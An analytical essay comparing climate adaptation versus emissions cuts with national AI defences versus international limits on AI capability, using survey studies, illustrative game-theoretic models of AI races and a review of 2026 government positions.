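Byfuglien and colleagues ran an experiment with 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato growers. One group watched a 90-second video about how cover crops, which farmers plant to protect the soil, could reduce agriculture's contribution to climate change. Another watched a video about how the same crops could make their own farms more resilient, and a control group watched no video. The farmers then rated their support, from 1 to 7, for a national agreement to cut emissions from farming.

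| | Average support before | Average support after | In favour after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No video | 4.5 | 4.47 | 54% |
| Mitigation video | 4.6 | 4.80 | 66% |
| Adaptation video | 4.8 | 4.92 | 75% |

Byfuglien and colleagues put the effect of the adaptation video at 0.44 points, with a standard error of 0.18, and found no significant effect of the mitigation video. But most of the 0.44 seems to have been there before anyone watched anything. Support in the adaptation group rose by about 0.12 points and in the control group fell by 0.03, so the video may account for only 0.15 points. Support rose slightly more in the group that watched the mitigation video. (Not every farmer answered both questions, so these changes are approximate.)

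When Byfuglien and colleagues excluded farmers who had strongly supported the policy beforehand, the estimated effect of the adaptation video fell to 0.10. They infer that the video mainly influenced people who already favoured the policy. The same pattern would also appear if the adaptation group happened to contain more strong supporters.

They also checked whether farmers applied for a cover-crop subsidy that year. About half had said they intended to, but only 15 to 17 percent of each group did. This measure was unlikely to reveal a trade-off between adaptation and mitigation, because cover crops both protect the farm and store carbon.

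General opinion surveys also find support for both adaptation and mitigation. *Public support for climate mitigation and adaptation policies across Europe* (Sanford, Mlakar and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27,910 people in nine countries. Respondents supported both goals but liked specific adaptation policies slightly more than mitigation ones. They judged adaptation mainly by whether they thought it would work, while their views on mitigation depended more on its costs and on politics. King's College London's *People want action on climate change adaptation and mitigation to improve lives* (2026) reports support for tackling the two together in a British survey of 7,000 people. Asking people whether they like each policy does not show which they would give up if they had to pay for both.

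### Hearing about a sea wall is not the same as having one

People in the experiments only learn about adaptation, whereas in the models a sea wall makes them safer. A farmer who watches a video about the threat to farms gains no protection and may feel more exposed. The Norwegian growers who saw the adaptation video became more concerned about local climate impacts, by 0.41 points. Information about adaptation could therefore increase people's worry even though living behind a finished barrier reduces it.

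Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018), in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, asked whether telling people what adaptation costs affects their support for mitigation. Byfuglien and colleagues cite this work as evidence that emphasising adaptation can strengthen that support. But we should expect cost information to have this effect if adaptation and mitigation are substitutes, because people who learn that sea walls are expensive have a good reason to want fewer emissions.

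A better survey experiment would give residents of a flood-prone town the same forecast and truthfully tell a random half that a barrier under construction will keep their street dry. It should also measure actions that take time or money, as *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (2024) did in an experiment on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, a technology that raises the same worry about complacency. The researchers asked 2,284 Americans about a carbon tax and also recorded their donations to climate charities and their clicks on petition links.

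### What country comparisons find

Studies of countries look at real policies, but most of them measure vulnerability or the capacity to adapt rather than adaptation itself.

*The effect of vulnerability on climate change mitigation policies* (Tubi, Fischhendler and Feitelson, 2012) compared over 90 countries between 1990 and 2011. Countries with more capacity to adapt declared stronger mitigation policies, the opposite of what we would expect if adaptation displaced emissions cuts. But adaptive capacity had no significant relationship with the policies that countries implemented. Expected climate damage had no effect on declared or implemented policies, which Tubi and colleagues attribute to the uncertainty of damage estimates. They conclude that countries with high adaptive capacity do not treat adaptation and mitigation as substitutes.

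That conclusion seems too strong. Wealth and competent ministries make it easier both to build flood defences and to write an emissions plan. A country can also have the capacity to adapt without having adapted.

Two later studies disagree about whether more vulnerable countries do more to cut emissions. *The domestic politics of international climate commitments* (Tørstad, Sælen and Bøyum, 2019) examined the pledges countries made under the Paris Agreement. It rated each pledge by how much the world would warm if every country made a comparable effort, from 1.2°C for the most ambitious to over 5.1°C for the least. Among the 149 countries with full data, a 1 percent higher score on a vulnerability index was associated with about 0.87 percent higher ambition, a result significant only at the 10 percent level. The relationship disappeared with two other ratings of climate policy, which covered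 53 and 28 countries.

Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2025), in *Too calm in the storm?*, found the opposite, even after controlling for income per head. Each extra point of vulnerability was associated with 27 percent lower odds of having signed the Copenhagen Accord with a quantifiable target, and 12.5 percent lower odds of having done so for the Paris Agreement. More vulnerable countries also passed fewer mitigation laws, and their emissions per head were higher than the other variables would predict.

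The Copenhagen figure is implausibly large. The paper scores Paraguay's vulnerability at 40 and Canada's at 30, and that ten-point gap would multiply the odds of signing by about 23. Galanis and colleagues report an increase of 269 percent because they add the ten one-point effects instead of compounding them. The index probably also reflects something besides climate danger, such as a government's ability to draft a numerical target. The results for laws and emissions follow countries from 1995 to 2017, but the listed controls do not include the year. If climate laws spread while improving public services reduced vulnerability, lower vulnerability would go with more laws even if neither affected the other. Galanis and colleagues say they have found an association, not a cause.

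The studies probably disagree largely because they measure climate action differently. Tørstad and colleagues use a rating with a higher standard for rich countries, so a modest pledge from a poor country can score well. A poor country with a growing economy has more difficulty signing up to a quantified target, passing laws and holding emissions down.

Neither result is strong evidence about the models, because in them a country's cuts depend on the harm from each extra tonne of emissions, and a vulnerability index measures something closer to total harm. Even a perfect index would group countries that face severe damage with countries that merely lack protection.

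Local policies show the same pattern as declared national ones. Lee, Yang and Blok's *Does mitigation shape adaptation?* found that European cities with more mitigation policy also had more adaptation policy, after accounting for local climate risks and national requirements to adapt. A city with a well-staffed climate office will probably do more of both.

### Why a simple correlation misleads

Wealth, exposure and public concern can each raise both adaptation and emissions cuts, so the two may be positively correlated even where one displaces the other. The two-country offset example, in which adaptation and emissions cuts are substitutes, illustrates this. In the first row below, the countries differ only in climate damage, which is twice as severe for country 1. The second row is the earlier case in which adaptation costs country 1 half as much.

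| Illustration | Country 1: adaptation | Country 1: emissions cut | Country 2: adaptation | Country 2: emissions cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage twice as severe in country 1 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Adaptation half as expensive in country 1 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

A researcher who saw only the first pair of countries would conclude that adaptation encourages emissions cuts, while one who saw only the second would conclude the reverse. Only the second comparison shows whether adaptation displaces emissions cuts, because its countries differ only in the cost of protection. Real countries differ in exposure, the cost of protection, income and politics, and researchers can control for these differences only as well as they can measure them. Exposure is especially hard to control for because vulnerability indices differ widely on which countries are most at risk.

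More data on adaptation will not by itself show whether it displaces emissions cuts. LSE's *Climate change adaptation laws and policies* (2026) finds that climate laws in 35 countries first focused on emissions and became more explicit about adaptation over time. Governments have passed more of both kinds of law as they took climate change more seriously, so rising counts show little about displacement. *Quantifying Climate Policy Action and Its Links to Development Outcomes* (2025) uses machine learning to measure how much weight national policies give to mitigation, adaptation and two related themes, but a government can give adaptation more space in its documents without having built anything.

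None of these studies isolates the effect of adaptation on a country's emissions policy. To do that, researchers would need countries that became better protected for reasons unrelated to their wealth, exposure or concern. For example, an international fund might pay for defences in countries just below an income threshold but not in those just above it, or coastal geography might make a barrier cheap in one country and expensive in a similar one. Researchers would then compare how emissions targets, carbon prices and actual emissions changed in the two groups after the defences were finished.

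Such a study would face two further problems. Few countries build defences large enough to change their national interest in emissions cuts, so the sample would be small. The comparison countries may also change their own cuts in response, as the models predict. When adaptation becomes cheaper for country 1 in the table, its cut falls by 0.098 from the countries' shared starting level, while country 2's rises by 0.020. A researcher who assumed country 2 was unaffected would estimate the effect at 0.118, a fifth too high. With many comparison countries, the error would normally be smaller because each would react less.

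Comparing towns within one country would give a larger sample. Researchers could test, for instance, whether districts behind a new flood barrier became less likely to vote for a carbon tax. This would link actual protection to actual political behaviour, but only that of voters.

### Complacent voters and strategic governments

In surveys, people do not seem to care less about emissions after hearing about adaptation, which is some reassurance about voters. But a government can still behave as the models predict. Its ministers may be as worried about the climate as ever and still use a new storm barrier to bargain for an easier emissions target, even if the barrier makes voters worry more about the sea.

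Public opinion could still restrain a government that wanted to do this, but the link between opinion and pledges looks weak. Among 38 countries, Tørstad and colleagues found no evidence that those with stronger public support for taking on emissions commitments under the Paris Agreement made more ambitious pledges. Support was high in all of these countries and varied little, which made any effect hard to detect. Even so, it would be rash to assume that a small rise in support after a video leads to a more ambitious national target.

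Evidence on strategic behaviour has to come from governments. Researchers could compare the targets and payments that delegations demanded before and after their countries completed major defences. They could also search ministry archives for signs that officials expected those defences to strengthen their bargaining position. Interviews with former negotiators might help, although few are likely to admit using a flood barrier to shift emissions cuts onto another country.

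## Applying the models to national AI defences

Governments worried about artificial intelligence (AI) face a choice similar to the one in these climate models. They can negotiate AI limits, which are international restrictions on developing or releasing AI capabilities. They can also build AI defences, which are national measures, such as hardened computer networks and disease surveillance, that reduce harm from capabilities that already exist or are spreading. A country with good defences may have less reason to accept limits, just as a country behind a sea wall may have less reason to cut emissions. Theory cannot establish whether this will happen, but it can identify the conditions under which it would.

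### From emissions to AI capabilities

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024, revised 2025), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues distinguish two ways of reducing the risk from AI. Capability-modifying interventions change which AI systems developers build or who can use them. Adaptation reduces the harm from AI without changing either. Bernardi and colleagues compare the first to cutting emissions and the second to adapting to the warming that still occurs.

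Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to write convincing emails to a company's staff, gets a password and sells stolen documents. The company could make staff contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise such emails, or keep false documents on its servers so that buyers cannot trust what they get. Bernardi and colleagues call these avoidance, defence and remedy, and national AI defences can include all three.

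They describe adaptation as a complement to capability-modifying measures, in the sense that society needs both. Those measures become less feasible as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. But they also argue that a well-adapted society can allow more open release and more uses of AI without unacceptable harm. In the economists' narrower sense, this makes adaptation and capability-modifying measures substitutes. Bernardi's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives the example of road safety. Because of measures such as seat belts and drink-driving laws, deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. More cars with fewer deaths may well be a good trade-off, but when countries make such trade-offs, each decides for itself and ignores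 the harm to the others.

| Climate models | AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A country's emissions | The AI capability its developers build or release | Others can copy or steal it |
| Benefit from emissions | Economic and military gains from AI | Also depends on what rivals have |
| World emissions | AI capability that could cause harm anywhere | One reckless actor may matter more than the total |
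| Adaptation | AI defences | May protect other countries, and may itself need advanced AI |
| Emissions treaty | AI limits | Members may find violations harder to detect |
| Free-riding | Benefiting from others' restraint while pressing ahead | Others' restraint also makes the race easier to win |

### Does a defence protect only the country that pays?

Defending one country against cyberattacks often protects others too, because countries use the same software. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in the database engine SQLite in July 2025, in time for developers to patch it before attackers could use it. The patch protected users everywhere. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) notes that a breach of a major technology company can affect millions or billions of people who rely on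 it. Other defences protect only the organisation that has them, such as a hospital's back-up servers.

Defending one country can also shift harm to others. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a defender can make attacking so unprofitable that the attacker gives up. A real attacker might instead attack a country with weaker networks.

Biological defences also vary in how much they help other countries. Early detection of an engineered virus gives every country more time to respond, while a stockpile of masks mainly protects the country that owns it. Whether a country can protect itself against loss of control on its own depends on the form it takes. Bernardi and colleagues discuss a gradual form in which people hand more and more decisions to AI systems. A country could guard its own ministries and courts against that, but it could not protect itself so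 easily from a powerful system that had escaped control abroad.

The offset example can show what spillovers change. In this illustration, e_i is a country's AI capability, E is the total for two countries, and a share s of each country's defence also protects the other:

W_i = e_i(2 − e_i) − ½(E − a_i − s·a_j)² − ½a_i².

If each country chooses its capability and defence at the same time and without an agreement, a = E/(2 + s) and E = 2(2 + s)/(3 + s).

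| Illustration | Defence, each country | Total capability | Welfare, each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence available | – | 1.000 | 0.25 |
| Half of each defence deflects harm onto the other country (s = −0.5) | 0.800 | 1.200 | 0.20 |
| No spillover (s = 0) | 0.667 | 1.333 | 0.44 |
| Half spills over (s = 0.5) | 0.571 | 1.429 | 0.59 |
| Full spillover (s = 1) | 0.500 | 1.500 | 0.69 |

With full spillover, countries free-ride on defence as well as on restraint, and each buys less defence because it can rely on the other's. Each is still better protected, since it benefits from a total of 1 unit of defence rather than 0.667. This gives it less reason to hold back its capability, so total capability rises by 0.167. Both countries are much better off. If defence deflects attacks onto the other country, both spend more on it than in the other cases and end up worse off than if neither could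 defend itself.

Spillovers also change what an agreement should cover. If the two countries first agree on their capabilities and then each choose their own defence, the agreement raises each country's welfare by 0.056 without spillovers. With full spillover it adds only 0.005, because the main remaining problem is that both spend too little on defence. Setting capability and defence jointly would add 0.027, with 14 percent more defence and 5 percent less capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar shortfall among AI developers, who bear only part of the harm from the risks they create and have limited incentives to invest in resilience.

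### How much harm can it remove?

A country has little reason to reject limits if its defences don't remove much harm, but cyber defences can probably remove a lot. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-run attacks observed so far exploited weaknesses that organisations already know how to fix, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. In one example from *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, where attacks cost little, investing in faster repair cuts the expected time a system stays compromised from 0.79 to 0.30. The defender's total cost, including the investment, falls from 6.57 to 4.10.

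But these gains may not last. In the model in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), attackers learn to get around AI defences, so the more a defender invests, the more an attacker gains from an extra unit of effort. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a similar contest over financial systems and concludes that only prevention built in beforehand reduces the part of the risk that is both system-wide and irreversible.

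If stronger AI makes existing defences obsolete, the usual argument can reverse, and investing in defence can give a country more reason to support limits. Furini and Bosello's point about flood barriers, which may fail if the water rises too high, also applies to networks. A country that has spent heavily on securing its systems against today's attack tools has more to lose from a model that can defeat all of those defences. This kind of complementarity looks rare in climate economics, but it seems more plausible for AI because attack tools change much faster than sea levels. The argument reverses only if the loss of past protection outweighs the reduction in harm that the defences still provide.

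Biological defences could remove much of the harm from a slow outbreak, but less from one that spreads before anyone detects it. National defences may remove almost none of the harm from a severe loss of control. So defences are most likely to weaken the case for limits on cyber capabilities, and least likely to weaken the case for limits that address loss of control, the risk that most needs an international agreement. A single cap on AI capability would address all three risks, but a government that had largely solved its cyber problem might give too little weight to the other two and oppose the cap.

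### Does it come before limits?

An early defence shifts restraint onto other countries only if it is hard to reverse, and most cyber defences need constant updating. Vaccine factories and better ventilation in public buildings last longer, so they come closer to what the commitment models assume.

Even a permanent defence shifts restraint onto the other country only if it protects mainly its owner. In the illustration, if both countries fix their defences first, one more unit of defence in country 1 changes country 2's capability by (3s − 1)/8, where s is the share of protection that spills over. Country 2 holds back a little more if there are no spillovers, but less if more than a third of the protection spills over, because country 1's defence then makes country 2 safer too. With full spillover, both countries foresee this and build only 0.43 units of defence instead of 0.5, and welfare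 falls from 0.69 to 0.66. Building early therefore leads to too little defence in this case, the opposite of the sea-wall race in the climate models.

Limits on release may also come before defences and give defenders time to catch up. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a period in which selected defenders receive a new AI model before its public release. This helps only if they put protection in place before adversaries obtain an equivalent model. In Commey's base case, the best period is 1.72 years, which gives defenders about a 72 percent chance of doing so. If defenders are slow and adversaries fast, a one-year head start succeeds only 11 percent of the time, and extending it indefinitely would barely help. Commey chose these values as illustrations, but by the same reasoning, a country still building its defences has grounds to support a temporary limit on release.

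### Total capability or one reckless actor?

Every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same harm no matter who emits it. Cyberattacks are somewhat similar, because more attackers with better tools generally do more damage. But a single group could cause a pandemic, and a single developer could lose control of a dangerous system.

Suppose harm in the illustration depends only on the more capable of the two countries, and each defence protects only its owner. Without defence, any common level of capability from 0.667 to 1 is an equilibrium. A country that raises its capability increases the harm to itself, while one that lowers it gives up benefits without reducing the harm, because the other country's capability still determines it. Both do best at 0.667 and neither gains by leaving that level, so they need to trust each other but do not face a prisoners' dilemma.

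Defence raises the lowest level the two countries can sustain from 0.667 to 0.8. It also reduces each country's gain from settling on the best level rather than the worst, from 0.17 to 0.05. Both countries are better off, but they have less reason to coordinate.

The problem is different when the harm depends on an actor that ignores every agreement. Restraint by everyone else then achieves little, so little is lost if defence replaces it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) names countries outside the agreement and covert projects inside member states as two ways it could fail. (Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field.) *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a world in which terrorists have acquired dangerous capabilities. Threats of retaliation would not work there,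 and governments would have to defend against each offensive technology.

### Defence that needs frontier AI

A country can build a sea wall and still close its coal plants, but the best protection against AI-run attacks may need AI that is nearly as capable as the attacker's. In that case, a limit on capability could weaken defences as well as threats, and a government that relied on such defences would have another reason to oppose the limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI can strengthen defences in cybersecurity and biosecurity, but that the same capabilities may speed up attacks.

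The effect of restricting access to an AI model depends on whom it delays. In Commey's model, sophisticated adversaries who cannot get a restricted AI model find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average, while ordinary defenders need 1.43 years, so restriction gives the adversaries a head start. Commey compares four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing an AI model openly with safeguards is best in 27 percent of cases when wide participation adds little to defence, and in 60 percent when it adds a lot. Keeping it under the developer's control does better when misuse by less skilled attackers is severe. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, and the analysis assumes a single planner rather than countries that negotiate.

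This problem differs between countries that produce frontier AI and those that don't. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run it. They argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the producing state can withdraw that access, as the United States showed in June 2026. A producer with strong defences would have more bargaining power in talks on limits, like the well-protected country in the climate bargaining example. Other countries might accept limits in return for guaranteed access to defensive tools. But defenders and attackers can use the same tools to find flaws, so negotiators would struggle to write an exemption that covered only defence.

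### The gain from outpacing rivals

A country also gains from being ahead of its rivals in AI, an incentive missing from the basic climate model. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that states without an agreement will sacrifice checks on AI systems to preserve their capability relative to rivals. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can substitute for people at most tasks.

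Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, put this gain at the centre of a simple model. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both suffer a cost c from the extra risk. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Mutual restraint is stable if

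c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

If this condition holds, the countries still have to trust each other, because mutual acceleration is also stable. If it fails, they are in a prisoners' dilemma.

The model has no defences, but they are easy to add. Suppose A is 10, B is 4, x is 0.3 and c is 2. The right-hand side is 1.2, so restraint is stable and each country expects 7. If country 1 then builds a defence that halves its own cost to 1, it will accelerate. Country 2 will accelerate too, because it faces the risk either way and does not want to fall behind. Country 1 ends up with 6 and country 2 with 5, so both are worse off than under restraint, even before counting the price of the defence.

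But a defence can also protect a country against the winner of the race. If it raises country 1's payoff for coming second from 4 to 6, the temptation falls to 0.8, below the reduced cost of 1, and restraint is stable again. The effect on restraint depends on whether defence reduces the fear of disaster more than the fear of losing.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible result in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* with a different model, in which two states either race towards superintelligence or pause. They assume a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins. For two equally capable states with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable if the harm from losing control is at least 1.59 times the value of a safe win. That threshold assumes the winner takes everything, and it falls to 0.81 if the winner's advantage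 is 30 percent smaller. Defences that made defeat less harmful could therefore make a pause much easier to sustain, even if they also made catastrophe somewhat less frightening.

Neither model lets a country pay to reduce its own share of the harm. Abraham and colleagues come closest by suggesting an extension in which one country might be better able to shift the risks onto others. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) also assumes a common loss from disaster. In its formulas, a smaller loss makes developing AGI worthwhile sooner, but does not change the point at which a player would rather lead than follow, because the player suffers the loss either way.

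Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that mutual sabotage is the equilibrium between the United States and China in a one-off game. Cooperation may become possible once the model includes catastrophic risks that build up over time. Defences that lowered those risks could remove that possibility. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats defeat by a rival as equally bad as a global catastrophe, but notes that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than have AI destroy them. If the model included this preference, states could be more tempted to break an agreement, especially when the risk of catastrophe is low.

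*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) contains the nearest thing to defence in a formal race model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, measured relative to the fastest possible pace of development. The threshold represents progress in safety research or how well institutions have prepared. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm is above the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

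In the model, firms can race at full speed or pace, which means keeping to the threshold once they have reached it together. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If the risk of disaster above the threshold is constant, only racing is an equilibrium when that risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), and only pacing is an equilibrium when it is above (1 − g)α. Both are equilibria when the risk is between these two values.

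With α = 2, β = 1 and a risk of 0.3, the firms race if safety advances at half the maximum speed, because the cut-offs are then 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 90 percent of that speed, the cut-offs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and pacing prevails because the firms lose little growth by waiting for safety. But if better preparation cut the risk above the threshold to 0.05, the firms would race again. Defences therefore support restraint when they quickly make new capabilities safe, but weaken it when they only make recklessness less dangerous.

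The model doesn't address who pays to raise the threshold, since the threshold rises by itself and protects both firms equally. For intermediate risks, pacing can fail if a firm can build up a large lead before its rival notices.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that major powers may hold back from destabilising AI projects because rivals could sabotage them. Hardening a country's data centres against sabotage would directly weaken this restraint, since the country would have less to fear from pressing ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think it unclear whether such deterrence would raise or lower the risk from misaligned AI overall, so losing it might not be bad.

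### When defences erode limits and when they support them

Defences would erode support for AI limits if they removed much of the harm a country expects from further capability gains but left the benefit of winning the race unchanged. Shared defences can also have this effect, since they raise total capability even more than private ones in the spillover illustration. Private protection is more worrying, though, because a country that has it may keep advancing its AI and leave others exposed. Securing a government's own networks against AI-run attacks is the closest match to this case, especially if the country also makes the AI it needs for defence.

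Support for an agreement to limit AI capabilities is more likely if new capabilities quickly make defences obsolete, since a country then needs limits to keep its defences effective. It is also more likely if defences make coming second in the race less frightening, or if they can keep up with capabilities that advance at a moderate pace. The agreement would have to leave defenders with the tools they need.

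The best argument for limiting AI to prevent loss of control is that no country can protect itself alone. National defences would weaken the case for limits mainly if governments overestimated those defences, or if the defences reduced other dangers that had made limits attractive. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence also risks war between great powers and a dangerous concentration of power. A government confident that it could control its own AI would still have these two reasons to want an agreement.

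## What governments and researchers say and do about AI defences and limits

Some researchers recommend AI defences because they would make restrictions on AI less necessary. Others want governments to use defences to get ahead of rivals. Some also worry that well-defended countries will approve AI models that harm countries with no defences. Governments are already paying for defences and taking positions on international rules.

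### Defences instead of restrictions

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the best case for defences as an alternative to restrictions. They object to "extraordinary" government intervention, meaning measures that respond to harm nobody has yet shown, burden companies rather than the people who misuse their products, or bypass normal lawmaking through emergency powers. They argue that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

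Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions meant to keep dangerous AI capabilities scarce would be burdensome and brittle. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and a dedicated inspection agency, and it was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the most advanced models and publicly available ones at a few months. A government would have to restrict openly published models and perhaps research too. If somebody then found a much cheaper way to train AI, a country that had relied on restrictions would have little else to protect it.

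Defences are spread across society, so they are less likely to fail all at once. When computer worms began causing billions of dollars in damage, companies improved security by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and patching it faster, and governments did not restrict access to the internet. Automated tools that anyone could download have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years, but they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. In biology, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials whether or not the attacker used AI.

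The comparison with older flaw-finding tools is weaker for AI agents that can also carry out the attack. The argument also covers only misuse, and national defences may achieve very little against loss of control. Kapoor and Narayanan do accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They estimate a few months, far less than the 1.72 years that Commey's model gives as the best head start for defenders, so a delay would often be too short to help unless defenders had begun preparing earlier.

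In the climate models, a country can protect itself alone but needs other countries' agreement to limit the danger. The essay also reverses this assumption, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions are the easier option within the United States. A president can restrict a few AI companies by order, while securing schools, hospitals and power grids takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. They expect a government that neglects defences now to impose harsher restrictions later. On this view, reducing the demand for restrictions is the purpose of defences rather than an unfortunate side effect. The essay is mainly about domestic policy, though, and its reasoning may not hold for a treaty.

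### Defences as an advantage over rivals

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that defences help countries compete. He expects damaging AI accidents to become routine as companies and governments connect AI agents to already complicated systems. The country that gains most from AI will then be the one that keeps most of the benefit after losses from accidents, which may not be the country that developed advanced AI first.

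Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up that loses 5 percent less to accidents than the leader does. To see when so small an advantage matters, suppose hypothetically that advanced AI brings each country 100 a year, and the runner-up gets it three years late. If the leader loses 95 a year to accidents, it keeps 5 and the runner-up keeps 9.75, so the runner-up is ahead in total after about six years. If the leader loses only 20 a year, catching up takes 243 years, or 27 if the runner-up loses half as much as the leader. Defences can therefore decide the competition quickly only if accidents consume most of what AI brings in.

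Governments do not yet seem to see AI defences as a way to compete with other countries. Jackson finds that the American AI Action Plan of 2025 presents rapid development and deployment as the source of national advantage. China's plans call for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but do not present them as a source of national advantage. This is some evidence against strategic overbuilding, in which a country invests in defences to shift the burden of restraint onto others, because a government would first have to see defences as a way to compete.

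A government that took Jackson's advice might expect to handle accidents better than its rivals, and so have less to fear from a race in which every country has accidents. But Jackson warns that in the worse scenarios the damage spreads across borders, so even a resilient country would want others to be careful.

### Countries that cannot defend themselves

Many poorer countries lack what AI defences depend on, such as security engineers, well-equipped hospitals, and officials who can get a quick answer from an AI company. A country with few electrical engineers will take longer to restore power after an attack on its grid. An insurgent group could use a foreign AI model to spread false stories in dozens of local languages about a new government that has no influence over the platforms carrying them. If governments in rich countries judge a model safe to release because their own societies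 can cope with it, it may still be unsafe for other countries.

The offset illustration for AI shows how large this effect could be. In it, two countries develop AI, and a share s of each one's defence also protects others. Now add a country that develops no AI and cannot defend itself. Before the other two have defences, total capability is 1 and the third country's loss is 0.5. If their defences protect only themselves, they raise total capability to 1.33, and its loss rises to 0.89. It is better off than before only if more than a third of their protection reaches it. (The illustration leaves out whatever the third country gains from using AI.)

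Some defences spread easily. A software patch written in California works in Nairobi if someone installs it, and countries can buy some protection from abroad. Disease surveillance and reliable public institutions are harder to copy or buy. This warning is therefore probably most serious for biological attacks, where a country needs working laboratories and clinics as well as information.

The warning also gives rich countries a reason to share their defences as they build them. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed a statement asking governments to give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted testing (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The signatories included the presidents of Kenya and South Africa.

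### What governments announce and what they support

Britain is spending on defences and asking for international rules. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would have four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts check developers' work, and AI stays out of the hands of bad actors.

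The same announcement includes £500 million of new money, on top of an earlier £200 million, to evaluate frontier models, use AI in cyber defence, and make councils, hospitals and schools more secure. It also promises a law with stricter cybersecurity rules for essential services, and a national cyber plan on 9 December. Some of the money goes beyond defences in the narrow sense, since testing AI models also helps governments enforce rules on developers.

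France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November. Its signatories promise common methods for testing frontier models, rapid alerts about serious incidents, and mechanisms that let developers shut their models down, even during training. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatory states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Early press reports listed six. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

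Neither the Paris Call nor the proposed Manchester Compact would cap AI capabilities. Finland's September statement comes closer, because it calls on countries to explore an international institution that could verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. But it would only commit countries to meet at those thresholds, without requiring them to stop AI development. Support for these texts is therefore weak evidence that a government would accept AI limits that required it to give something up.

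The United States is the clearest opponent of international control. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and said, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). At the same assembly, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The US government also plans to use AI to protect critical infrastructure (Starks, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*, 2026).

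China's position is harder to classify. On 14 September it released a new version of its AI safety framework, with recommendations on technical countermeasures (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). Nine days later, its ambassador called at the Security Council for international cooperation and for equal weight on development and security. But China signed neither the Paris Call nor the September statement. At the same Security Council meeting, Russia's representative said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*).

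### Do officials connect the two?

If the worry about AI defences is right, we would expect some officials to eventually argue that their country is now safe enough not to need limits on AI. The American officials who reject limits have given other reasons. Trump spoke of keeping the lead in AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause.

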